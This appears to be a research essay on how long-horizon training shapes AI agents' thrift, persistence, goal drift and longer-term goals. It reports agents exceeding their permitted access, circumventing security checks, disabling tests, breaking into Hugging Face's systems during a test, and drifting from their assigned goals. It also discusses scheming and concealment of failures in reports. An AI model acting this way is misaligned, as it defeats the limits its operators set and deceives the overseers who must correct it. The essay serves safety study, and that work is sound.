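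The agents trained on step budgets shortened their work and also did more in each step. In AppWorld, one step can contain several app calls. Among runs that stayed within budget, three of the budget-trained 9-billion-parameter models made about 1.9 calls per step with a budget of 10, and 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32. The control made about one call per step throughout. Training had the opposite effect in the previous section's AppWorld experiment, probably because that experiment didn't penalise extra steps, which made working in small pieces more worthwhile.

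All the models in the study by Lamb and colleagues were instructed to combine calls under a step budget, so the idea came from the prompt. Training with a penalty made the agents follow this instruction and adjust how much they combined calls to fit the budget. The evidence that agents reallocate other resources is weaker. Token use rose with the budget and with task difficulty, but that doesn't show whether agents cut unnecessary text or useful reasoning. The number of app calls depended mostly on task difficulty and changed little with the budget.

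The skill carried over to unseen budgets and, for step budgets, to a different set of personal-assistant tasks. Most comparisons used a single training run, and repeated runs of one method differed by around ten points at intermediate budgets, so the ranking of similar methods is uncertain. The gap between the control and the best budget-trained agents is more reliable because it appeared with both model sizes and every resource tested.

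To spend a budget well, an agent must also forecast how much the remaining work will take. Liu and colleagues observed that models often underestimate their own consumption. *BAGEN* (2026), a study of training agents to make such forecasts, found that models trained with reinforcement learning alone ended up answering that every task was impossible to finish, and that they needed supervised examples first.

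### When the context window fills up

The context window is also a budget, but it differs from the token budgets in these experiments. Lamb and colleagues counted only the tokens that agents wrote against the budget. A context window also fills with tool output, so one command that prints a long file can use more space than many turns of reasoning. Unless the harness reports how much space is left, the model has to estimate it.

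How a model should behave near the limit of its context window depends on what happens when the window fills. If the episode ends with zero reward, training favours finishing before then, even if the work is somewhat worse. If the harness compacts the history, as in Composer 2's training, the model can continue and loses only the information that the summary leaves out. Cursor reports that the model often summarised several times on hard problems. A model that learned to finish early because of a zero-reward cutoff could leave work undone in a harness that compacts, even though it had room to continue.

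None of these studies tests whether models do this. They vary stated budgets or the number of turns, which doesn't separate the effect of a filling window from that of a long history. A direct test would give a model the same unfinished task and history, report different amounts of remaining space, and compare how soon it stops and how much it checks its work. If it hurried only when the reported space was low, the cause would be its estimate of the budget. If it hurried regardless of the reported space, the length of the history would be a more likely cause.

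### Thrift and acquiring resources

Thrift means getting more done with a given budget, whereas acquiring resources means enlarging the budget or securing something for later use. The experiments by Zhu and colleagues and by Lamb and colleagues show that training can teach thrift within a task. They can't show whether it also teaches acquisition, because no action could increase the budget. In the notation of Lamb and colleagues,

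$$b_{t+1} = b_t - \kappa(a_t)$$

where $b_t$ is the remaining budget and $\kappa(a_t)$, the cost of an action, is never negative. Unspent turns were also worthless once the episode ended, so the agents had no reason to save them for another task.

The budget-trained agents generally spent more steps or tokens when their budgets were larger, and higher spending went with more solved tasks. They don't appear to have learned a general reluctance to spend either, since an agent that valued unspent turns for their own sake would have kept its spending low even with a generous budget.

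Still, the incentive that teaches an agent to save turns could also teach it to acquire more of them in a different environment. The agent with a finished patch and four turns left would raise its chance of success from 80% to 90% if it could obtain two more turns. If the turn limit were stored in a file that the agent could edit, and the grader ignored the change, outcome reward would favour editing the file. The extra turns, like the script in the file-conversion example, would be useful only until the episode ended. The SysAdmin experiments gave models opportunities to acquire resources and rarely found power-seeking, but they didn't vary the training budget.

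## Persistence after failures and blocked actions

The most controlled evidence on how the length of training material affects persistence comes from imitation, not reinforcement learning. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia trained Qwen3-8B to imitate the command-line work of a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2. They trained four versions on the same 59,407 trajectories, with each trajectory cut off after roughly 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens of the larger model's output, depending on the version. Each version then attempted every Terminal-Bench task eight times.

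| Cut | Successful attempts | Without an error on the way | After recovering from an error | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 78 | 17 | 61 | 10 hours |
| 8K | 97 | 25 | 72 | 22 hours |
| 12K | 111 | 29 | 82 | 35 hours |
| 16K | 110 | 27 | 83 | 51 hours |

Successes rose by 42% from 4K to 12K and then levelled off. Recoveries rose more slowly than error-free successes, so their share of all successes fell from 78% at 4K to 74% at 12K. But when the researchers sorted the successes on 36 tasks by hand, the share of recoveries rose from 39% at 4K to 44% at 16K. The totals therefore don't clearly show that longer demonstrations taught recovery in particular.

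Individual tasks give better evidence. In one, the agent has to repair the build of an old Fortran program, and the build always fails before the agent can fix it. The 4K model succeeded in 2 of 8 attempts and the 16K model in 7 of 8, though the 16K model's runs were only about two steps longer. In a web-scraping task, the 4K model tended to give up on the real problem. It saw the bug but dismissed it as acceptable, or corrected the final report but not the faulty data file. The 16K model recovered from errors in four of its five successes on this task, once after 22 steps.

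Beyond 12K, the extra persistence brought little benefit. The agent succeeded equally often at 12K and 16K, but its successful runs lengthened from an average of 10.8 steps to 12.7. In some failed runs on the scraping task, the 16K agent had already produced a working script, then noticed a small formatting flaw and either kept trying to fix it or broke the script while trying. Dang and colleagues describe a shift from giving up early at 4K to productive persistence at 12K and over-persistence at 16K.

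In one of the paper's examples, a task involving the text editor Vim, the 8K model succeeded in 5 of 8 attempts, averaging 13.0 steps per run, while the 16K model succeeded in 3 of 8, averaging 23.1 steps. This is limited evidence of over-persistence, because the paper treats differences of one or two successes in eight attempts as noise, and the 4K model had the longest runs on this task, at 28.3 steps. The average length of successful runs is also an imperfect measure of over-persistence, because it rises when a model becomes able to solve tasks that need many steps. For example, recovering the password of an encrypted archive took around 30 steps, and only the 12K and 16K models succeeded.

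The cause of the shift is also uncertain. Cutting trajectories at 16K tokens instead of 4K gives the model more tokens to learn from, which is why training took five times as long. It also changes which endings are in the training data. With a 4K cut, only short trajectories keep their endings, so the model may learn to finish early because all its examples of finishing are short.

Training on trajectories cut at a longer length doesn't have to make a model's runs long. The researchers also trained models in two stages, first on all trajectories cut at 8K, and then on some of the longer ones cut at 16K. For the second stage, they chose the continuations to which the first-stage model assigned the highest probability. The best of these models made 126 successful attempts, more than any model trained in one stage. On a task to repair a Python installation, a two-stage model and the ordinary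 16K model both succeeded every time, but the two-stage model averaged 9.9 steps and the ordinary one 17.5.

None of these models received a reward. They learned later actions, including repairs, by copying them from the examples. The study therefore shows that longer demonstrations can change how long an agent keeps going, but it can't show that a late reward does the same.

### OpenAI's account of a long-running model

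The most detailed first-hand accounts of such persistence in models trained by reinforcement learning come from OpenAI. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model that the company designed to work on its own for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry.

According to OpenAI, earlier models that ran into the limits of their environment stopped and returned to the user. The new model often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways to act outside those limits. In one evaluation, it had to improve the training of a small language model. Its instructions were to post the results only to an internal chat, but the benchmark's rules called for a public submission. The model followed the benchmark's rules, spent about an hour on the obstacle, exceeded its permitted access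 and published the result. Earlier models gave up on the public submission.

The earlier models in this comparison were less persistent, but they also failed to find a way past the obstacle, and a model that hasn't found one has less reason to continue. OpenAI published neither the length of the newer model's training episodes nor a comparison with a model that differed only in that length, so the difference in persistence could come from other changes between model generations.

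OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the failures it had seen. It also found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs. After it trained the new model to remember them better, the model stayed within them through longer runs. This suggests that some unwanted persistence comes from losing track of a restriction, a problem related to goal drift. Forgetting doesn't explain every case, because in another incident the model wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was getting around a security check.

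OpenAI also added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory, not just single steps, and can pause a session. When the company replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and it judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. It gave no figures for the effect of the memory training alone, so the contribution of each change is unknown.

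### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI wrote in an August 2026 technical report that the agents rarely gave up on a task and could become more likely to take part in the intrusion as tasks got harder and reasoning got longer. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on an improvised message board.

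METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that a "highly-persistent internal model" accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. It also finds that impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat. METR's investigation did not cover how this behaviour arose in training. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI had trained the model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Its persistence was therefore a deliberate aim of training, so the intrusion is poor evidence that long episodes produce persistence as a by-product.

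### When another attempt is worth making

A single failure often says little about whether to continue. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, built a text puzzle in which the right decision is exact. An agent has to open a chest and can use a key or a hammer. On a normal chest, the key works 80% of the time and the hammer never does. On a changed chest, the key never works and the hammer does. If a share $\nu$ of chests have changed, the probability that this one has changed after $k$ failures of the key is

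$$\pi(k) = \frac{\nu}{\nu + (1-\nu)\,0.2^k}$$

The key's chance of working on the next try is then $0.8\,(1-\pi(k))$, and the hammer's chance is $\pi(k)$. With $\nu = 0.05$, the chances are:

| Failures of the key so far | Key works next time | Hammer works next time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 5% |
| 1 | 63% | 21% |
| 2 | 35% | 57% |
| 3 | 11% | 87% |
| 4 | 2% | 97% |

If an agent has only one try left, it should try the key again after one failure but not after two. An agent that keeps turning the key is persistent, but it ignores the evidence from its failures. Useful recovery means adjusting the next action to that evidence.

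In real tasks, unlike in the puzzle, it also matters whether the agent has permission. If an agent can't edit a file because the file belongs to an administrator, retrying the edit ten times is futile. Taking administrator rights that nobody gave it might work, but it is still unwanted. A developer who measures only whether continued effort leads to success will count taking those rights as a good recovery.

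### Blocked coding tasks

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents stop when their own evidence shows that they can't finish. They took 102 repair tasks that an agent could normally solve and added twelve kinds of obstacle. Six of these, such as a read-only file system, needed outside help. Three prevented testing but still allowed a useful repair, and two disappeared if the agent tried again. In the last kind, the reported bug was already gone. An agent therefore couldn't succeed on every task by always stopping at the first error or by never stopping.

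For each kind of obstacle that doesn't clear by itself, the researchers defined in advance what the agent must have observed before it could reasonably conclude that it was stuck. For a protected file, a rejected edit was not enough. The agent also had to check who owned the file or fail to change its permissions. With $t^*$ as the step at which the evidence is complete, $B$ as the step limit and $N_{\text{post}}$ as the number of later tool calls, they measured persistence as

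$$S = \frac{N_{\text{post}}}{B - t^*}$$

The limit was 80 steps, and the evidence was complete after about 7.5 steps on average. An agent that has all the evidence at step 8 and makes 60 more calls uses 83% of its remaining 72 steps.

Across eight recent models, agents collected enough evidence to show that they needed outside help in 98.6% of the runs that required it, yet they used up their whole budget in 33.5% of those runs. The budget was rarely too small, since 98.5% of runs with no obstacle or a temporary one finished within it. Some agents tried to gain access they had not been given or disabled tests they were supposed to pass, and every detected attempt came after the agent already had enough evidence that it needed help. These attempts occurred in 3.89% of runs with the basic tools.

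The researchers then gave the agents a tool for handing the problem to a person and told them when to use it. The share of runs that used up the budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, and unsafe attempts after the evidence was complete fell to 0.68%. The same models usually stopped when they had a clear and acceptable way to do so, which means much of the over-persistence was not a fixed drive to continue. However, the tool caused a few agents to hand over problems that another try would have solved, and it made almost no difference to Qwen3-Coder-30B, which rarely used it.

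Chen and colleagues attribute over-persistence to training that rewards completing tasks. This is plausible, but they compared finished models whose training differed in many ways, so their results don't establish the cause. They also chose obstacles for which the right response is known. In ordinary work, an agent often can't tell whether a task is impossible or just hard, and giving up early would sometimes be wrong. But *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do* (2026) reports that, on tasks agents couldn't complete with the tools they had, those that carried on used two to five times as many tokens as those that stopped early.

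### Why outcome reward may not teach an agent to stop

Suppose a developer trains an agent with a pass/fail reward and no penalty per turn. On a solvable task, an agent that gives up after two failures gets no reward, even if a third attempt would have succeeded. On an impossible task, the agent gets 0 whether it stops honestly at step 8 or continues until step 80. GRPO gives no learning signal when every attempt in a group fails, so training reinforces persistence on the solvable tasks without teaching the agent to stop on the impossible ones.

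The incentive is worse if the model succeeds in one attempt by exceeding its permissions. Suppose it stops and correctly reports that it needs help in 15 of 16 attempts, but in the other it takes access it was not given and passes the tests. That attempt is the only success in the group, so it gets a large positive advantage, and training makes the unauthorised route more likely and the honest report less likely. If the grader detected the breach and scored it −1, with the honest reports still at 0, the effect would reverse.

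OpenAI's August report describes rewards of this kind in its training. Some tasks had become impossible to complete as intended because a tool or resource was missing, and models sometimes earned reward by going outside the task's limits. OpenAI found that this behaviour became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face intrusion. The increase fits this reasoning, but the models were presumably also becoming more capable, which would make such attempts succeed more often.

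If success earns 1 and any report of being stuck earns 0.3, an agent does better by giving up whenever its chance of success is below 30%, and it will abandon the hard tasks from which it most needs to learn. The reward for stopping therefore has to depend on whether the task really was blocked, so the developer must know which tasks are blocked. Developers know this when they add the obstacles themselves, as Chen and colleagues did for their test, but accidental obstacles, such as the missing files in OpenAI's training, are not labeled.

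A penalty per turn would at least discourage pointless retries, which agents don't reliably stop by themselves. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that models with 7 to 8 billion parameters recognised when search results were useless but mostly kept searching. Search-R1, which was trained with outcome rewards to use a search engine, had not learned to stop on such evidence either. A rule in the harness that counted useless results did end these searches, though it could also end them just before a source recovered.

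### Learning to try something else

Outcome reward doesn't always make an agent stubborn. In the chest puzzle, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on nine million games, so that they knew exactly what each model had seen. They then applied a form of GRPO that rewarded only leaving the room within the step limit. For a chest that had changed 5% of the time, the share of choices that went to the hammer moved as follows:

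| Failures of the key | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 10% |
| 2 | 56% | 77% |

The trained models retried more after one failure and switched more after two, and both changes were in the right direction. The models learned from the reward when to stop relying on the key, even though most successful games used it.

This worked only when the models already switched fairly often. The researchers reduced the number of examples in which a player switched after two failures. When players switched in at most 1 in 232 decisions after two failures, none of the 90 runs learned to switch. Training cut the models' already small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half. The models hardly ever tried the hammer, and the key kept earning rewards.

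More training could overcome this. About half the runs learned to switch when the researchers expected around 35 groups to contain an attempt in which the model switched and won. With four to eight times the original training budget, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had learned before. Once a run learned to switch, it usually did so for all nine kinds of obstacle in the test, including one for which the model had never tried the alternative during training.

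The experimental setting was very different from a coding agent's work. Most of the models had about 10 million parameters, the games allowed only four to seven moves, and the researchers did not test whether longer episodes change the result. The agents were always allowed to use the alternative tool and could not earn any reward by asking for help.

The same obstacle could still affect training that rewards asking for help. If a model asks in one attempt in a thousand, a group of 16 attempts has only a 1.6% chance of containing a request. Getting 35 groups that contain a request to reinforce would take about 2,200 groups of attempts at blocked tasks. This is only a rough guide, since the number needed varies with the training method. But a model like Qwen3-Coder-30B, which seldom asks for help even when it has a tool for it, may first need examples to imitate.

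## Whether agents keep to their goal over long runs

An agent can keep working for hours without keeping to the goal it received. Counting its steps shows that it is persistent, but not what it is pursuing. Suppose an investment agent has to minimise the carbon emissions of a fund's portfolio. It has a fixed budget each quarter, and it may pursue profit at first, until the fund reaches a certain size. At least four things can go wrong:

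| Failure | Example | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Execution error | The agent misreads a table and buys an oil stock | It reverses the purchase once someone points out the mistake |
| Forgotten instruction | It still aims for low emissions but overspends its budget | A reminder of the budget solves the problem |
| Goal drift | After many emails about poor returns, it buys more and more oil stocks | Its choices shift although its instructions stay the same |
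| Subgoal replaces goal | The fund reaches the required size, but the agent keeps pursuing profit | It continues after the subgoal has served its purpose |

More skill would help an agent that misread a table and is still trying to cut emissions, but it would make the problem worse if the agent's goal had become profit.

### How small errors limit long runs

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate the longest task that an agent completes with success rate $s$ if it gets each step right with probability $p$ and can't repair mistakes. It has about

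$$H_s \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps. At 99% accuracy per step, the agent finishes tasks of about 69 steps half the time. At 99.5%, it manages about 138 steps, and at 99.9% about 693. An improvement of half a percentage point, which would hardly show up in a test of single steps, can therefore double the length of an achievable run.

To measure execution separately from planning, the researchers gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, almost always got the first turn right, but after 15 turns fewer than half its runs were free of mistakes. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, the share of error-free runs would have taken about 69 turns to drop below half.

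Accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a chosen mix of right and wrong ones. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so some of the decline came from length alone. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. They argue that a model trained to predict likely text tends to continue a record full of mistakes with another mistake. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfectly accurate after 100 turns of correct history, but they were still less accurate when the history contained errors.

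The thinking versions of Qwen3, which were trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation. Or they may have approached each turn afresh because the history left out their earlier reasoning. Some evidence supports the second explanation. Their reasoning did not refer to earlier answers, and removing old turns from the history also helped models that don't think before answering.

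Thinking also let models do far more in a single turn. OpenAI's GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 could add up 432, while large models answering directly failed with more than six numbers. But the task measures how reliably a model follows a procedure, not whether it would keep to a goal when faced with a competing objective, because the task doesn't include one.

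### Where longer tasks break down

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied failures on more realistic tasks. They collected over 3,100 trajectories from GPT-5 and Claude 4 models working on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They lengthened the tasks by inserting necessary steps or by combining several tasks into one.

As tasks got longer, success declined slowly at first and then dropped sharply. The drop came earlier for website and robot tasks than for operating system and database tasks. The longer website and robot tasks were mainly combinations of independent tasks, so success would fall with each added task even if the agent did every one as well as before. The drop therefore doesn't show that agents have a breaking point at a particular length.

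They sorted the failures into seven types using a language model as judge. About 72.5% were problems that arose during the run, such as bad plans, misread instructions and early mistakes that affected later steps. The remaining 27.5% were false assumptions, lost memory and what they call catastrophic forgetting, in which the agent ignores an instruction that is still in its context. In one example, a shopping agent filtered for new products, then went through many pages and put a refurbished one in the cart. (OpenAI found the same kind of problem in its long-running model.)

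Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer. However, their main text breaks failures down by domain, not by task length, and they checked the judge against a person on only 40 trajectories. None of the seven failure types covers an agent that has taken on a different goal, so the study can't show how often that happens.

### Goal drift in a simulated fund

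Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested for goal drift directly. Their agents managed a simulated investment fund, with instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions. The two goals favoured different stocks. In one setting, over 30 quarters, the agents received emails and news articles that argued for the competing goal but never ordered them to adopt it.

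The drift score compares the share of available money that an agent invested in line with its goal in a run without pressure, $\phi_b$, and in the test run, $\phi_e$:

$$GD = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. All four models drifted when the prompt only stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted most from the profit goal.

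Telling the agents that the assigned goal was their "one and only goal" greatly reduced drift. Some of the original drift may therefore have come from a reasonable reading of a vague instruction, since a human fund manager would also consider investors' complaints. Appeals to helpfulness, such as an email about the needs of pensioners, drew agents away from the goal more effectively than blunt demands did.

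Another setting tested whether a subgoal could replace the goal. The agents first had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, as a step towards reducing emissions. They then had to notice this, buy low-emission stocks and sell the others. The profit phase lasted up to 64 quarters, and the longest runs exceeded 100,000 tokens.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, though in the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell a few it already held. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. The agents were generally more likely to keep unsuitable stocks than to buy new ones. When the researchers also applied pressure and then asked the agents what their goal was, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named a goal other than the one it was assigned, but GPT-4o mini did in most runs, so its failures were not just trading mistakes.

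Context length was not the main cause of the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with equally long filler text, most drift scores were much lower. When they instead replaced the agents' earlier responses with meaningless sentences, scores rose with the number of such responses, which suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their own past behaviour. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, but the explanation fits the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found.

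If an agent keeps buying oil stocks because it is copying its earlier actions, it hasn't necessarily come to value profit. Its weights didn't change during the run, so it should return to its assigned goal in a new session without the old history.

### What changed with newer models

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All of them showed almost no drift under 30 quarters of pressure. The prompt was more explicit than in the original study, but GPT-4o mini still drifted in the new tests.

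Newer models often lost this robustness when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Thinking models resisted it better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. When the inherited history included a 32-quarter subgoal phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten quarters.

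Most of the other models recognised the right goal in that test and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the unsuitable stocks they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this failure to sell as goal drift. It looks more like poor execution or a missed instruction, because a model that had adopted the old goal would have kept buying those stocks.

The strongest sign that behavior depended on history came from a test in which each model pursued profit for 15 quarters before the researchers changed the goal in its system prompt to low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking mostly did too. The researchers edited the original prompt without announcing the change, so failure to notice it could also explain why some models kept pursuing profit.

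The effect of an inherited history also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where the agents only had to put patients in order, most models recovered from GPT-4o mini's mistakes. The researchers ran each emergency room test only five times, compared with ten for the fund.

### Whether failures become less consistent

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing different things each time. They ran models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, at least 30 times on most questions and split the error into bias, the error of the average answer, and variance, the spread around it. Their measure is the share due to variance:

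$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

A model that always picks the same wrong answer scores 0. One whose errors are entirely due to random variation scores 1.

On science questions, coding tasks and safety questionnaires, errors became less consistent as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, but even on the same question, longer attempts were less consistent than shorter ones, although about equally accurate. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but not on the hardest. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, but an agent often can't do this when its actions are irreversible.

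Hägele and colleagues suggest that future failures may therefore look more like industrial accidents than like sustained pursuit of a wrong goal. Critics on the forum LessWrong dispute this. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, points out that the measure is a ratio, so it can be high in a model that hardly ever fails. He also objects that bias can come from a lack of ability rather than a wrong goal.

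The arithmetic for coding tasks supports both objections. Suppose an agent passes a software test with probability $q$, with a pass scored as 1 and a failure as 0. The squared bias is $(1-q)^2$ and the variance is $q(1-q)$, so the total error is $1-q$ and the error-incoherence is $q$. An agent that always fails because the task is too hard has an incoherence of 0, as if it were pursuing a wrong goal. A more reliable agent also counts as more incoherent on a single test. If training raises its pass rate from 50% to 90%, its error falls from 0.5 to 0.1 while its incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

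*Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* offers another possible explanation for the difference between shorter and longer attempts. It argues that longer reasoning can make more of the possible answers look plausible. If so, the result would reflect the questions rather than the models.

The measure also compares separate runs, not different moments within one run. An agent could pursue a different wrong goal in each run, keep to it throughout, and still count as incoherent. In the discussion of RobertM's post, one of the paper's authors agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name and that they had not studied consistency within a single transcript. They have since revised the paper and the accompanying blog post to clarify the definition.

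### Two readings of the evidence

Incoherence may currently make a model less likely to pursue a wrong goal for long. GPT-4o mini's behaviour supports this reading, since a model that loses its assigned goal after 16 quarters would probably lose a harmful one too. Menon and colleagues agree that this weakness limits the risk of deception and manipulation, but warn that agents that drift less would not be limited in this way and might also be harder to correct.

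But this protection is weak, and it is already weaker in newer models. GPT-5.1 kept to its goal in nearly all the fund experiments. An agent that loses its goal can also cause harm by accident and is less useful, so developers have strong reasons to fix the problem.

On the other reading, training for long tasks selects against this incoherence. If the investment agent earns a reward only for low emissions at the end, training reinforces the attempts in which it returns to that goal after the profit phase, because they score better than the others. RobertM similarly notes that AI companies are working hard to build systems that reliably solve difficult problems over long periods.

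One author replied that companies try to reduce total error and put no meaningful pressure on how it divides into bias and variance. This may be true, but it doesn't address the concern. The coding example shows that an agent can become more reliable while its remaining errors become less consistent. Sustained pursuit of a wrong goal depends on whether the agent can keep to a goal within a run, and long tasks reward that ability.

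Training reinforces keeping to the goal that earns reward, and that goal isn't necessarily harmful. The danger is greatest when the reward is wrong. Hägele and colleagues accept this, and expect errors from badly specified objectives to dominate as models become more capable. Training may also select less strongly for keeping to a goal if the harness restates it throughout the run, because the model then doesn't have to keep track of it on its own.

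None of the studies varied the training horizon, but several findings bear on whether training helps agents keep to their goal. The closest case is the thinking versions of Qwen3, which were trained with reinforcement learning and were unaffected by their own mistakes, though this may be because their history left out their reasoning. GPT-5.1 did better than GPT-4o mini, which also suggests an effect of training, but the two models differ in much more than the length of their training episodes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better with thinking on in the test with the changed prompt. This is weaker evidence, because thinking can be switched on or off in the same model, so the difference need not come from training.

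Running the takeover test by Menon and colleagues on one model before and after training on long episodes could provide better evidence. If that training selects against incoherence, the later version should return to the goal more often after taking over from an agent that has drifted, even when the harness doesn't repeat the goal.

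## Whether learned goals reach beyond the training episode

An agent that keeps to its goal throughout a run may or may not care what happens afterwards. Suppose training scores the investment agent on its portfolio's emissions at the end of the last quarter. The agent might want emissions to be low only at that moment, or for as long as the fund exists. In most episodes, both goals lead to the same trades and earn the same reward.

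Training directly rewards only the goal that ends with the episode, because nothing that happens after scoring can change the score. A goal that reaches past the episode changes the agent's behavior only when the two goals conflict. For example, an agent with the longer goal might spend its last budget on a campaign for a carbon tax years later and finish with a worse portfolio. Training would then make that choice less likely.

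In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes how far ahead a model's goals reach from the period in which an action's consequences can affect the model's training updates. If a training run lasts from January to July, that period can't exceed six months, but the run can still produce a model that cares about later outcomes. Similarly, evolution has never selected for effects a trillion years ahead, but some people care about them.

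### Shah's argument from the length of training

Rohin Shah, who leads work on alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, argued in an interview published by 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that the limited span of training makes ambitious long-term goals unlikely by default. He expects developers to use reinforcement learning over "a week or a month at most", not a year, so the natural prediction is that a model will take opportunities to cheat or collect reward within that time. A goal that would motivate taking over the world would need a significantly longer horizon.

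Shah accepts that training could easily teach a model to deceive people on short tasks, and that this might generalise to longer ones. He knows of no argument that rules this out, and he considers the risk plausible enough to work on. He claims only that it isn't the default outcome.

The argument relies partly on a forecast about episode length, which outsiders can't check because the leading developers don't publish their limits. But there is a practical reason to believe the forecast. Carlsmith notes that a developer who wants a model to maximise a company's profit over a year doesn't have time to run many year-long episodes. Agents that keep learning while people use them could weaken this practical limit on episode length because, as *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) points out, continual learning blurs the line between training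 and use.

### Why a goal may have no time limit

Carlsmith's main argument that models may learn goals reaching beyond the episode is that goals don't come with time limits by default. A model given five minutes to solve a maths problem may learn to want the problem solved even after the five minutes are up. It may also not think in minutes at all. If it learns to finish a task within 100 clicks, for example, it's unclear what it would want once it understands calendar time.

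Training penalises a longer-term goal whenever pursuing it lowers reward. For example, a model given five minutes to solve a problem scores nothing if it spends them writing a letter that urges the world to solve it within a century. A goal without a stated time limit can also be short-term in practice. If a model's goal is to answer honestly, it achieves that goal once it gives an honest answer, and the goal may not extend to what follows.

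Developers can strengthen this penalty by offering the model a choice between reward now and a larger benefit after the episode, and training it not to choose the later benefit. Carlsmith thinks this works best before the model has situational awareness, which means knowing that it is in training and what the training rewards. A model that already wants long-term benefits and understands its situation might choose the immediate reward to keep training from changing its goal. He uses the term "schemer" for a model that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later.

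Carlsmith also considers whether training could extend a goal's time horizon because scheming would earn more reward. He is doubtful, because training changes a model in small steps and each step would have to improve the score. Making a model's curiosity extend a few minutes further ahead wouldn't make it scheme. Similarly, he argues, a tiny change to the brain of a man who mainly wants to spend time with his family wouldn't make him devoted to the far future. But he doesn't rule it out, since small steps can have surprising results in a model with so many parameters.

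Carlsmith argues that the basic case against goals that extend beyond the episode is as strong for month-long episodes as for five-minute ones, because training doesn't reward caring about what happens after either ends. He still thinks longer episodes make such goals somewhat more likely, because an agent that practises reasoning about distant consequences develops habits and knowledge that a long-term goal could use. He offers this as an intuition and doesn't cite an experiment that tests it.

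Training on short episodes doesn't guarantee that a model learns only short-term goals. A developer could reward a model after one day based on how much its actions seem likely to raise profits over the next three years. If the assessor is good enough, pursuing long-term profit may earn the most reward. MONA's approval reward works similarly because the overseer judges an action's longer-term prospects. MONA therefore shortens the optimisation horizon without necessarily shortening the goal horizon. Carlsmith adds that such assessments are a noisy guide to which long-term goal the model has learned. An assessor might correctly foresee the profits but miss the harm to other people.

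Carlsmith gives a probability of about 25% that a goal-directed, situationally aware model with somewhat more than human ability would be scheming to a substantial degree if trained with common methods on varied long tasks. He says this number comes from his gut. Scheming requires a goal that outlasts the episode, so his probability for such goals must be at least as high. Carlsmith and Shah both consider scheming plausible, but neither treats it as the most likely outcome.

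### Deception learned from human feedback

Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher, argued in 2022 that training on human feedback could lead to the same danger. An interviewer for 80,000 Hours summarises this line of argument as a concern that inaccurate feedback may accidentally teach models to deceive people. For example, if an agent hides a failed test in its report and the rater gives it a high score without noticing, training reinforces the concealment.

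This explains how a model could learn to deceive within an episode. For its goal to extend beyond the episode, the model has to generalise from seeking a good rating this week to something like seeking permanent control of the ratings. Shah replies that this wider generalisation is possible but not the default.

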